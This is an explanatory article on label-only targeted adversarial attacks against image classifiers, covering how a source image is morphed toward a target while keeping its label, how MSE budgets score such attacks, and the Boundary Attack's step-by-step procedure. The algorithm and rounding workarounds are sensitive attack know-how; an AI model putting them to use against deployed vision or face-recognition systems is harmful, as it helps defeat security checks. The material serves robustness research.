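# Moving one image toward another while a classifier keeps the first label, and the mean squared error used to score it

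## What does it mean to move one image toward another while the label stays the same?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "fish" or "cat". An attacker can start with a photograph of a fish and change it step by step until people take it for a particular photograph of a cat, while the classifier still returns "fish". This is an example of an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately builds an input that makes a machine-learning model go wrong. Researchers study these attacks partly to find security holes and partly to learn how machine vision differs from human vision. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pair of animals to illustrate a method that needs only the classifier's labels.

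At the start, a person sees a fish and the classifier outputs "fish". At the end, a person sees a cat and the classifier still outputs "fish". Images partway through can show parts of both. Li and colleagues also attacked Microsoft Azure's online face detector, starting from a photograph of a cat, in which the detector found no face, and moving toward a portrait of a woman. With the older method they ran for comparison, the images show the woman with two cat-ear shapes behind her head, and the detector still finds no face. Such leftovers can fade with enough steps. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, moved an image of a dalmatian toward one of a tiger cat. They reported that after about 10,000 calls to the classifier, people clearly see a cat with no trace of the dog, while the label is still "dalmatian". This is their own reading of one example rather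 than the result of a test with viewers.

### Images as points, labels as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Li and colleagues used, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. With each number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the picture is one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. To move one image toward another, the attacker changes its numbers so that the distance between the two points shrinks.

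The classifier computes a confidence for each category at every point in that space, including the vast majority that look like television static. The confidences add up to 1, and the label is the category with the highest confidence. All the points labelled "fish" form a region. The surface where that region meets its neighbours is the decision boundary, and the top two confidences are equal there.

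*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err even though it resembles a valid input to a human. The finished fish-to-cat image fits this definition. The untouched fish photograph does not, since its label is correct, but attack papers often call it adversarial too. Brendel and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call an image adversarial when it meets the attack's criterion, so the classifier's decision may make perfect sense to a person. Here the criterion is that the classifier labels the image "fish", and the untouched photograph meets it.

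*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the usual definitions of untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered image any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one label that the attacker chose beforehand. Fish-to-cat is targeted because the classifier must label the cat picture "fish", not "dog" or "bus".

The targeted kind is much harder. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) tested both kinds on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and allowed 5,000 queries per image (a query is one picture sent to the classifier for an answer). The median Euclidean distance between the final picture and the one it had to resemble was 2.30 for the untargeted attack and 38.79 for the targeted one. They attributed the gap partly to the stricter goal and partly to the targeted attack's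 starting point, an arbitrary picture from the wanted category.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can learn from the classifier. With gradient access, or white-box access, the attacker has the network itself and can compute how its output changes with each pixel value. With label-only access, also called hard-label or decision-based access, each query returns only the top label. Some online services fall in between and return confidences as well. Li and colleagues consider the label-only case the realistic one. Their example is logging in to a phone by face, where the user learns only whether the check passed.

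Adversarial training is a defence in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that small changes to a picture no longer flip the label.

### The problem in symbols

Write $x_s$ for the fish photograph where the attack starts and $x_t$ for the cat photograph that it has to resemble. Let $F(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to an image $x$, let $m$ be the number of pixel values, and let $D$ be some measure of distance between two images. The two photographs have different labels. The attacker's problem is

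$$\min_{x \in [0,1]^m} D(x, x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x) = F(x_s), \qquad \text{starting at } x = x_s .$$

Li et al. and Chen et al. both pose the problem this way, apart from notation. $D$ is most often the Euclidean distance. Minimising it also minimises the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared distance divided by $m$.

The formula uses the distance $D$ in place of a human viewer's judgment, on the assumption that an image with a small enough distance to the cat photograph also looks like it. The fish photograph enters the constraint only through its label, so the best possible answer is the same for every fish photograph the attacker might have picked. The choice of photograph does affect where the search begins and, because these searches can get stuck, where it ends.

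The formula also makes the attack easier to run than it sounds. The image must have the same label as $x_s$, and $x_s$ itself meets that constraint, so the attacker has a valid answer before sending any queries. It is a poor answer, because a photograph of a fish is usually far from one of a cat, but every later step only has to improve on it.

The more familiar kind of attack starts from the cat and adds a disturbance until the label changes. For much of the run, the attacker may have no image that gets the wanted label. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an early example, the L-BFGS attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the size of the disturbance and the classifier's loss on the wanted label. No particular weight guarantees that the result gets that label, so the attacker has to rerun the optimisation with new weights until one works. Brendel and colleagues' procedure starts from a large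 disturbance and shrinks it, which they present as an inversion of nearly all earlier attacks.

A 100% success rate means little if success depends only on the label. Li and colleagues report that rate, and they also point out that every image from this type of attack succeeds by nature and that the difference lies in quality. The field therefore scores these attacks by distance and counts a run as a success only when the MSE to the target image falls below some budget.

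The easiest improvement is to blend the two photographs in growing proportions of cat. At some point the label must change, because it is "fish" at one end and something else at the other. If it first changes at 60% cat, then just before that point the attacker has an image that is still labeled "fish", with about 40% of the original distance left, or 16% of the original MSE. To a person, this image looks like a double exposure. Blending in more cat would change the label, so to get closer the attack has to leave the straight line between the two photographs.

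Where does the best image lie? Take any image strictly inside the fish region. The confidences change continuously from point to point, so a small enough step toward the cat keeps the label and shortens the distance, which means that the image was not the best one. The best one must therefore lie on the decision boundary. Whether the attacker can actually reach it depends on a convention. Chen and colleagues work with the quantity

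$$S(x) = \text{confidence in the wanted label} - \text{highest confidence in any other label},$$

and demand $S(x) > 0$, which excludes the boundary itself, so that the attacker can come as near as desired to the closest point without landing on it. Li and colleagues accept $S(x) \ge 0$. The permitted images then form a closed and bounded set, and a closest one exists. For real image files, with 256 possible values per colour, there are only finitely many pictures and the distinction disappears.

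A valid start is guaranteed only if the method can use the fish photograph as it is. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-only attack that considers only versions of the cat image in which each pixel value is raised or lowered, all by the same amount, and a photograph of a fish is almost never one of those. The attack can still use the fish photograph to choose which values to raise and which to lower, but on ImageNet only about 10% of the patterns chosen this way led to the wanted label at any amount tried, compared with 0.5% of patterns from pictures of unrelated categories. An attacker working under that restriction therefore has to search for a first valid image.

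### Only the last image, or the whole path

The constraint applies only to the final image. An attack could pass through "dog" and "lampshade" and still solve the problem, as long as the last image is classified as "fish". Label-only attacks do keep every accepted step classified as "fish", but they do so in order to always have a valid image. Many of their queries still cross the boundary of the "fish" region. The method of Chen and colleagues depends on these queries, because it works out the direction of the boundary by comparing which small random changes lose the label and which keep it.

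Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, asked for something stricter. They wanted a path from the source image to the neighbourhood of the target image on which the classifier gives the source label, with high confidence, at every point. Let $f^j(x)$ be the confidence in category $j$ for image $x$. They define the level set and the superlevel set of a confidence $p$ as

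$$L_f(p,j) = \{x : f^j(x) = p\}, \qquad L_f^{+}(p,j) = \{x : f^j(x) \ge p\}.$$

The level set of "fish" at $p$ contains the images that the classifier labels "fish" with confidence exactly $p$, and the superlevel set contains those with confidence at least $p$. The stricter problem is to move from an image of a fish to one very close to an image of a cat without leaving the superlevel set of "fish" for some high $p$. In practice, the algorithm checks after each step that the confidence has not fallen more than a fixed amount below its value for the source image. In one example, a goose becomes a Scottish terrier, and the standard network ResNet-50 labels all the images along the way "goose" with very high confidence.

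These two versions of the problem have different best images. In the first, the best image lies on the boundary, where "fish" ties with another label. The two labels' confidences add up to at most 1, so each is at most 50%, and with 1,000 categories they could in principle be far lower. The stricter version therefore rules this image out for any $p$ above one half.

Two morphed images can therefore have the same MSE to the cat photograph but give different evidence about the classifier. An answer to the first version shows that the region the classifier labels "fish" comes close to that photograph. An answer to the second version shows that a continuous path of images, all confidently labeled "fish", connects a real fish to a near-copy of the cat photograph, which is a stronger and, I think, stranger fact about a vision system.

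A label-only attacker cannot check the stricter constraint because they never see the classifier's confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues used gradients.

### Which image is the "target"?

The field's terms are easy to confuse, especially "target". In a targeted attack, the target class is the label that the attacker wants the classifier to output. In the fish-to-cat problem, the target class is "fish", but the target image, the one to resemble, is the cat.

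The confusion arises because papers describe the same process in different ways. The finished picture is a cat photograph altered so that the classifier labels it "fish", and most attack papers treat the cat as the original and "fish" as the goal. Li and colleagues instead describe the moving image, which starts as the fish and moves toward the cat. Brendel and colleagues combine the two descriptions, writing that they start from a sample of the "target class" (here, fish) and reduce its distance to the "target image" (the cat).

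The meaning of "source" also changes between papers. Li and colleagues use it for the fish. Wiyatno and colleagues, explaining the attack of Brendel and colleagues, use "source image" for the picture that the result should resemble and call the starting picture the "seed". Yuan and colleagues use neither word, calling the cat the "benign input" and the fish a "target-class reference".

| Work | Where the attack starts (fish) | What it should resemble (cat) | The label to keep ("fish") |
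|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | source-image | target-image | malicious label |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | source image | target image | source class |
| Brendel and colleagues | sample of the target class | original image, also target image | target class |
| Chen and colleagues | image in the target class | original image | target class |
| Wiyatno and colleagues | seed | source image | adversarial class |
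| Yuan and colleagues | target-class reference | benign input | target class |

Newer work still uses the terms inconsistently. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) again uses "source image" for the image that the other is moved toward, whereas *QEBA* uses it for the image being moved.

The attack starts from the source image and must preserve the source label, which is the label the classifier gives that image. The target image is the one the attack tries to resemble. The morphed image is the attack's current or final output. If the attack succeeds, the final morphed image is close to the target image and still has the source label.

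## What does an MSE budget allow, and how is an attack scored against it?

To find the MSE between a morphed image $x$ and the target image $x_t$, subtract one from the other value by value, square the differences and average them:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,x_t)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-x_{t,i})^2=\frac{\lVert x-x_t\rVert_2^2}{m}.$$

Here $\lVert x-x_t\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean distance, which attack papers usually call the L2 distance.

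MSE comes in squared units, which are hard to picture. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the units of the pixel values themselves. Multiplying the RMSE by 255 gives grey levels, the steps in which an ordinary image file stores each colour value. People who work on image compression more often quote the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

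where $L$ is the width of the allowed pixel range. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out that PSNR helps when images have different ranges and otherwise adds nothing to the MSE. With values from 0 to 1, $L$ is 1, and every tenfold cut in MSE adds 10 decibels.

Li and colleagues scored their attacks at budgets of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values, the conversions are:

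| MSE budget | RMSE in grey levels (out of 255) | PSNR | L2 distance | Same budget with pixel values 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.5 | 20 dB | 38.8 | 650 |
| 0.001 | 8.1 | 30 dB | 12.3 | 65 |
| 0.0001 | 2.6 | 40 dB | 3.9 | 6.5 |

Cutting the MSE budget tenfold reduces the typical pixel error by a factor of only about 3.2, the square root of ten.

The table also helps interpret older results. Chen and colleagues' targeted attack reached a median L2 distance of 38.79 after 5,000 queries, which is an MSE of 0.010 and almost exactly matches the first row. The median was 71.99 after 1,000 queries (MSE 0.034) and 10.95 after 20,000 (MSE 0.0008). They also convert L2 distances into an average change per pixel in "bits", by which they mean grey levels. That average is a root mean square, so the plain average of the changes is usually smaller.

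An MSE budget limits the total squared change, which the attacker can distribute anywhere in the picture. At a budget of 0.001, the total is about 150. The attacker can shift every value by 8 grey levels, or turn a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white and leave the rest of the cat photograph untouched. A fainter patch can be larger, about 23 by 23 pixels if each value in it is off by 0.3. So a leftover piece of the fish can remain within a strict budget if it is small or faint. The MSE does not measure whether a person would notice it.

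### How far a plain blend gets

The straight-line blend of the two photographs shows how demanding these budgets are. After a fraction $a$ of the way from source to target, the image is $x_a=(1-a)x_s+a\,x_t$. Its difference from the target image is $(1-a)(x_s-x_t)$, and squaring gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x_a,x_t)=(1-a)^2\,\mathrm{MSE}(x_s,x_t).$$

To meet a budget $\tau$, the blend therefore has to go at least $1-\sqrt{\tau/\mathrm{MSE}(x_s,x_t)}$ of the way.

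Suppose the photographs start at an MSE of 0.1 from each other, an illustrative but plausible figure. In *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran seven label-only attacks against an adversarially trained network. The slowest still had an average MSE of 0.0926 after 1,000 queries, so the image pairs presumably started at least that far apart.

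If the MSE starts at 0.1, the blend must go 68% of the way to the target image to meet a budget of 0.01, 90% to meet 0.001, and about 97% to meet 0.0001. To meet the 0.001 budget, the classifier would have to return "fish" for a picture that is 90% cat and 10% fish. If the label flips halfway, the blend stops at an MSE of 0.025, which is over all three budgets.

That halfway blend cuts the MSE by 75%, but its RMSE is still 40 grey levels, and the attacker has to cut that by another factor of five to reach an MSE of 0.001. A large percentage drop in MSE may therefore come from little more than blending.

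### Two standard scores

Researchers run an attack on many pairs of images and then have to boil the results down to a few numbers. Li and colleagues define the two scores that most later work in this line uses. Let $e_i(Q)$ be the MSE between the morphed image and the target image for pair $i$ after $Q$ queries, and let there be $n$ pairs. The average MSE and the success rate are

$$A(Q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(Q),\qquad R(Q,\tau)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } e_i(Q)\le\tau}{n}.$$

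The curve of $A(Q)$ against $Q$ falls, and it falls sooner for a more efficient attack. The success rate measures only the share of the pairs for which the attack got within the MSE budget $\tau$ before it ran out of queries.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the budget $\tau$. Li and colleagues compared their attack, QEBA, with Chen and colleagues' older HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had a success rate of 76%, 16% or 2%, depending on which of the three budgets is used.

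Researchers also tend to set a higher threshold when the attack is harder. Li and colleagues plotted success at 0.001 for ImageNet and at 0.00001 for a network that recognises faces of 100 people, which they found much easier to attack. Liu and colleagues used 0.001 for ordinary networks and 0.01 for an adversarially trained one. After 5,000 queries on ImageNet, their attack, DBA-GP, succeeded on 48% of pairs against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 22% against the adversarially trained network. The budget for the adversarially trained network was ten times as large, so the gap would be wider at equal thresholds.

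Two attacks can have the same success rate but very different average MSEs. Liu and colleagues report that against the standard network VGG-16, with 5,000 queries and a budget of 0.001, QEBA and DBA-GP both succeeded on 36% of pairs, but the average MSE was 0.0096 for QEBA and 0.0036 for DBA-GP. The successful pairs add at most 0.00036 to either average, so nearly all of it comes from the other 64%. Those pairs must average about 0.015 for QEBA and between 0.005 and 0.006 for DBA-GP. The two attacks are equally good for someone who needs images within the budget, but DBA-GP is better for someone who cares about the average distance.

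With small query budgets, the success rate may not distinguish between attacks. After 1,000 queries against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all seven attacks that Liu and colleagues tested had a success rate of 0%, although their average MSEs ranged from 0.019 to 0.043.

### Means, medians and the choice of pairs

Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues take the mean over pairs. Brendel and colleagues take the median of the MSEs, and Chen and colleagues take the median of the L2 distances. The choice matters because these searches sometimes get stuck. If nine of ten pairs end at an MSE of 0.0005 and one gets stuck at 0.05, the median is 0.0005, within a budget of 0.001, but the mean is 0.00545, more than five times the budget. Both are valid, but comparing one paper's mean with another's median tells a reader very little.

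A practical advantage of medians is that squaring a median L2 distance and dividing by $m$ gives the median MSE, apart from a small discrepancy when the number of pairs is even, so the conversions of Chen and colleagues' results above are safe. A mean does not convert this way. If two pairs end at L2 distances of 10 and 70, the mean distance is 40, which converts to an MSE of 0.011, but the mean of the two MSEs is 0.017.

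Many of these percentages also rest on few images. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each used 50 random pairs per dataset, so each pair counts for two percentage points. A success rate of 36% means 18 of 50 pairs, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 24% to 50%. Comparisons between attacks on the same 50 pairs are more reliable, since a hard pair lowers every attack's success rate, but comparisons between papers don't have this advantage. For HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet, at 5,000 queries and a budget of 0.001, Li and colleagues report 16% (eight pairs) and Liu and colleagues 6% (three pairs). The papers attacked different networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and drew their pairs at random, so the gap could come from the network, the pairs or luck. Chen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs from ten categories. Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 for each dataset, which narrows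 the interval to about three points either way.

Results depend on which image pairs researchers choose as well as how many. Two portraits against similar backgrounds start much closer together than a fish and a cat, so the attack has less distance to cover with the same query budget. All of these groups also keep only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, so their success rates apply to those images and not to all photographs.

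An attack's score also depends on its query limit. Brendel and colleagues let their attack run until it converged, which took about 1.2 million queries per image in their untargeted test on ResNet-50. Their targeted attack on ImageNet reached an MSE of 0.0000099, about a tenth of the strictest budget in the table above, but that result doesn't show what the attack could do in 5,000 queries.

Some papers instead measure how many queries an attack needs to succeed. Yuan and colleagues report the mean and median number of queries over successful runs only. They print the success rate next to these figures because an attack that solves only the easy cases will look fast. In their CIFAR-10 test, on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, two attacks had a median of about 1,300 queries, but one succeeded in 39% of runs and the other in 81%. They also report two scores that avoid this problem.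 One is the area under the curve of success rate against queries, divided by the query limit, which amounts to the average success rate over all query budgets up to 5,000. The other is the number of queries at which the success rate over all runs first reaches a fixed level, such as 20%.

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, define a model's robustness as the smallest disturbance that meets the attack's criterion, averaged over many images. An attack finds only an upper limit for that smallest disturbance. If it stops at an MSE of 0.02, it may have missed a valid image at 0.001. Rauber and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake a failed search for a robust model, and they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest result for each image.

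Chen and colleagues write that accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, an 11.0% success rate left an accuracy of 87.58%. The formula suits untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. It is misleading for the fish-to-cat problem, because a failed run means only that the attack found no image labelled "fish" within the budget. There may well be an image just as close to the cat that the classifier labels "dog".

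### Pixel range and image size

Many programs store pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies every difference by 255 and every MSE by 65,025. Wang and Bovik's article shows distorted pictures with MSEs near 309, or about 0.0048 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is between the two looser budgets. Foolbox, the software Rauber and colleagues describe, divides every value by the width of the allowed range before it computes a distance, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the result.

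Papers do not always print the scale next to the score, but a reader can often work it out. Brendel and colleagues describe their method with pixel values from 0 to 255 and report a targeted ImageNet score of 0.0000057 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known gradient-based method. Chen and colleagues use values from 0 to 1 and report an average L2 distance of 0.96 for the same attack on ImageNet. Squaring that distance and dividing by 150,528 gives 0.0000061. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 0.000035, compared with Brendel and colleagues' 0.000030. The match is closer than expected, since the networks differ and one paper uses means while the other uses medians. A difference in scale would have made the scores differ by a factor of 65,025, so Brendel and colleagues' scores must also be on the 0-to-1 scale.

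If every value in an image is off by the same amount, the L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of values, while the MSE stays the same. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the ImageNet picture has 49 times as many. An MSE of 0.001 is therefore an L2 distance of 1.75 on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on ImageNet, seven times as much. The L2 distance of 3.9 for the strictest ImageNet budget would be an MSE of 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

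This makes MSE the better measure for comparing typical pixel errors across datasets. The attacks may still differ in difficulty, because a larger image gives the attacker more values to adjust but also means the label-only search requires more queries.

### Limiting the largest change instead

Many papers instead limit the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any single value. Yuan and colleagues count an attack as successful if this change is at most 0.03 (about 8 grey levels) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 0.2 (about 51 grey levels) on ImageNet.

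If every value changes by exactly $r$, the MSE is $r^2$. An L-infinity budget of $r$ lets values change by less but not by more, so the MSE is at most $r^2$. For a budget of 0.03 this ceiling is 0.0009, just inside the 0.001 MSE budget. For 0.2 it is 0.04, which is four times the loosest MSE budget in the table and forty times the middle one. GuidedRay, the attack of Yuan and colleagues, comes close to the ceiling because it raises or lowers every value by the same amount, except where a value reaches pure black or full brightness first. An ImageNet image changed by their full budget can therefore count as a success for them and still fail every MSE budget that Li and colleagues used.

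A low MSE, by contrast, guarantees almost nothing about the L-infinity distance. Even an MSE of 0.0001 leaves room to switch five pixels from black to white, the largest change possible. The halfway blend from earlier shows that the two measures can rank images in opposite orders. Its MSE of 0.025 is well below 0.04, but it breaks the L-infinity limit of 0.2 if the fish and cat photographs differ by more than 0.4 in any of their 150,528 values, as almost any two photographs do.

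The kind of closeness an attack achieves also depends on which distance it minimises. Chen and colleagues tested one version of their attack that minimised L2 distance and another that minimised L-infinity distance. In the targeted ImageNet test with 5,000 queries, the largest change to any pixel value had a median of 0.219 for the L-infinity version. An image with that largest change could have an MSE as high as 0.048, while the median MSE for the L2 version was 0.010.

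### Why researchers settled on MSE

Wang and Bovik do not think that MSE predicts human judgments of image quality well, and they wrote their article partly to persuade engineers to look for alternatives. They nonetheless list good reasons for its popularity. It has no settings to tune, and it costs one multiplication and two additions per value. It is smooth and convex, so its gradient is easy to compute. With respect to the morphed image, that gradient is

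$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{MSE}(x,x_t)=\frac{2}{m}(x-x_t).$$

Gradient descent on the MSE moves the image straight toward the target, and every value that moves closer to its target lowers the error. L-infinity is more awkward to minimize because it depends only on the largest error at any moment, so reducing the others doesn't lower it.

All images with the same MSE to the target image lie on a sphere around it, so an attacker can separate sideways moves, which keep the distance, from inward moves, which reduce it. Brendel and colleagues built their attack on this separation. The MSE is also the same whether one adds up the squares of a disturbance over pixels or over wave patterns, as long as the patterns are perpendicular to each other and have unit length. One version of QEBA searches among such patterns.

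The last reason on Wang and Bovik's list is convention. Earlier papers used MSE, so new ones must use it to compare results. Something similar probably happened with these attacks. The three people who wrote the Foolbox paper also wrote the paper on the Boundary Attack, the label-only method that Brendel and colleagues scored by median MSE. The Foolbox software library includes both that attack and MSE as a ready-made distance. Chen and colleagues' attack later became available in Foolbox, and Liu and colleagues built theirs on the same library. Its documentation lists MSE first among its distances, ahead of mean absolute error, L-infinity and a count of changed values. It also explains how to add a new distance by writing one short function, so researchers using Foolbox were not limited to MSE.

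## How can an attacker who sees only labels make the move?

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only method that worked on deep networks and large photographs. Before that, attackers had two cruder options. They could train a substitute network on the classifier's labels and hope that images that fooled the substitute would also fool the original. This worked on handwritten digits, but no one had shown that it worked on more varied pictures. They could also move away from the target image in a random direction until the label changed, but this required changes orders of magnitude larger than other attacks did.

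The Boundary Attack is a random walk. The attacker starts from the fish photograph, tries small random changes, and keeps a change only if it brings the image nearer to the cat photograph and the classifier still returns "fish".

### One round of the walk

Let $x$ be the current image, $x_t$ the target image and $d$ the Euclidean distance between them. The sideways step is a small fraction $\delta$ of $d$, and the step toward the target is a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of $d$.

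1. The attacker draws a random number from a bell curve for every pixel value and scales the whole set of changes, $\eta$, to a length of $\delta d$.
2. They add $\eta$ to the image and pull the result back onto the sphere around the target image, so that the distance is still $d$:
$$x' = x_t + d\,\frac{x+\eta-x_t}{\lVert x+\eta-x_t\rVert_2}.$$
3. They send $x'$ to the classifier. If the label is no longer "fish", they throw $x'$ away and start a new round from $x$.
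4. If the label is still "fish", they take a small step toward the target image: $x'' = x' + \varepsilon\,(x_t - x')$.
5. They send $x''$ to the classifier. If the label is "fish", $x''$ becomes the current image. Otherwise they go back to $x$.

The attacker also clips any value that leaves the allowed pixel range. A successful round multiplies the distance by $1-\varepsilon$ and the MSE by $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1% cuts the MSE by about 2%. A round takes one query if the sideways step fails and two if it passes. The distance never grows and the attacker always holds a valid image, so they can stop at any time.

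Without the sideways step, the attacker would only blend the two photographs and would get stuck where the straight line between them meets the decision boundary.

### The same walk on a sheet of paper

In two dimensions, the target image is a dot and the decision boundary is a horizontal line some way above it. The classifier labels everything above the line "fish". The current image is just above the line, far to the left of the dot. We can draw a circle around the dot that passes through the current image.

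A sideways step slides the image along this circle. If it slides down, it crosses the line and loses the label. If it slides up and to the right, it moves further above the line, which leaves room for a step toward the dot. That step brings it back near the line, but further right than before. Repeating these two steps moves the image along the line until it is directly above the dot, at the point of the "fish" region nearest to the target image. The circle only touches the line there, so sliding either way takes the image out of the region.

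Real boundaries are curved, so they can have several points that are each closer to the target image than the boundary points around them. The walk can end at any of these. Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted version of their attack ten times on the same image, and the runs settled on basically two solutions, at similar distances.

### How the step sizes adapt

The attacker doesn't know in advance how large the steps should be, so the attack adjusts both sizes as it goes. When the sideways step is small enough, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, so about half of the possible steps should keep the label. The attack reduces $\delta$ if far fewer do, and increases it if the share is close to 50% or higher. It likewise reduces $\varepsilon$ when too many steps toward the target fail, and increases it when too many succeed. The walk has converged when $\varepsilon$ is practically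 zero.

For a perfectly flat boundary, some geometry shows where the 50% comes from and why the walk slows down. Let $\theta$ be the angle, seen from the target image, between the current image and the nearest point of the boundary. Let $z$ measure how well a random sideways step happens to line up with the best sideways direction, from $-1$ (exactly wrong) to $1$ (exactly right). For an image on the boundary and a small $\delta$, the sideways step keeps the label if

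$$z\tan\theta > \frac{\delta}{2},$$

and the largest step toward the target that then keeps the label is

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \delta z\tan\theta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

When $\delta$ is tiny, the first condition only requires $z$ to be positive, which is true of half the random steps. Near the end of the walk, $\theta$ approaches zero, so $\delta$ must also shrink to keep half of the steps valid, and $\varepsilon$ must shrink even faster.

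The number of dimensions matters because it affects the size of $z$. A flat drawing has only two sideways directions, and one of them is right. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the best one, and the typical size of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 1/388. Even with the ideal $\delta$ for such a draw, a successful round shortens the distance by a fraction of only $\tan^2\theta/(2m)$. That is about one part in 3,000 when the image is ten times as far from the target as the nearest boundary point is, and one part in 300,000 once the MSE is down to twice its minimum. Early progress is therefore fast, and the last stretch takes most of the queries.

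### The targeted experiments

For the targeted tests, Brendel and colleagues started each run from an image that the network correctly labelled as the required class. The dalmatian-to-tiger-cat run, which took about 10,000 calls, started from the photograph of the dalmatian.

The experiments used 1,000 images each from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet. On the two smaller datasets, the attack had to make the network give each image the next label in the list of ten classes, such as labeling a 3 as a 4. The ImageNet experiments used a randomly drawn target label, the same one for every attack.

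They compared the Boundary Attack with the gradient-based attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had published the year before. It works from the other end. In the terms of the fish-to-cat problem, it starts at the cat photograph and uses gradients to minimise

$$\lVert x-x_t\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\bigl(\text{highest other score} - \text{score for "fish"},\ 0\bigr),$$

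where the scores are the network's raw outputs before it turns them into confidences. A search over $c$ finds the smallest weight at which the label becomes "fish". It was a strong opponent. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, still counted it among the two most effective gradient-based attacks four years later.

| Dataset | Boundary Attack, median MSE | Carlini-Wagner attack, median MSE | RMSE in grey levels, Boundary Attack | RMSE in grey levels, Carlini-Wagner |
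|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0065 | 0.0048 | 20.6 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.000033 | 0.000030 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet (VGG-19) | 0.0000099 | 0.0000057 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The grey levels use the 0-to-1 scale, which the comparison with Chen and colleagues' distances supported. Carlini and Wagner's results are also consistent with it. Their average L2 distance on MNIST was 1.76, an MSE of 0.0040. On ImageNet, with pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, it was 0.96, an MSE of 0.0000034.

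The Boundary Attack's typical pixel error was 5% to 32% larger than that of an attack with full access to the network. In the untargeted test on VGG-19, its median MSE was 0.00000029, lower than the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.00000057 but higher than the 0.00000019 of DeepFool, another gradient-based method. Its targeted score on the same network was 34 times its untargeted score.

These scores apply to networks of the time, and none of those in the table had adversarial training. Brendel and colleagues took the two small networks from Carlini and Wagner. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 80% of images correctly, when the best models reached about 95%.

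### What happens when the image becomes a file

An ordinary image file can't store a change of 0.8 grey levels, because every value in it is a whole number from 0 to 255. If the changes in the ImageNet results follow a bell curve, rounding returns just under half of the values to what they were in the target image. Rounding raises the MSE by only about 0.0000013, but the walk ends beside the decision boundary, where a small shift can change the label. The problem looks worse for the untargeted result on VGG-19, where the typical error is only 0.14 grey levels. Under the same assumption, rounding would return nearly every value to what it was in the original photograph, which would also restore the original label.

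In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) measured this loss for 20 attack tools. They ran the Boundary Attack against VGG-19 on 100 ImageNet photographs. After 5,000 iterations every run had succeeded, at an MSE of 0.000019, but only 28% of the images still counted as successes after rounding. When they stopped at 1,000 iterations, the MSE was 0.00036, or 4.8 grey levels, and 51% kept the label after rounding. A random nudge to an image on a flat boundary would lose the label about half the time, so 51% is roughly as expected. The lower figure of 28% may mean that the region with the wanted label curves away over the distance that rounding moves the image. Fixing the step setting at one grey level and turning the adaptation off raised the share to 62%, but also raised the MSE to 0.016, which is over even the 0.01 budget.

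Rounding also weakens the Carlini-Wagner attack, but this is easier to fix. In Bu and colleagues' test, rounding cut its success rate from 100% to 10%. When the wanted label had to win by a larger margin, 99% of the attacks still succeeded after rounding, at an MSE of 0.0000059. An image saved as a file can therefore keep its label while differing from the target by only about 0.6 grey levels on average. Carlini and Wagner also describe rounding first and then changing one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, and they report that this never failed. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide how to round each value.

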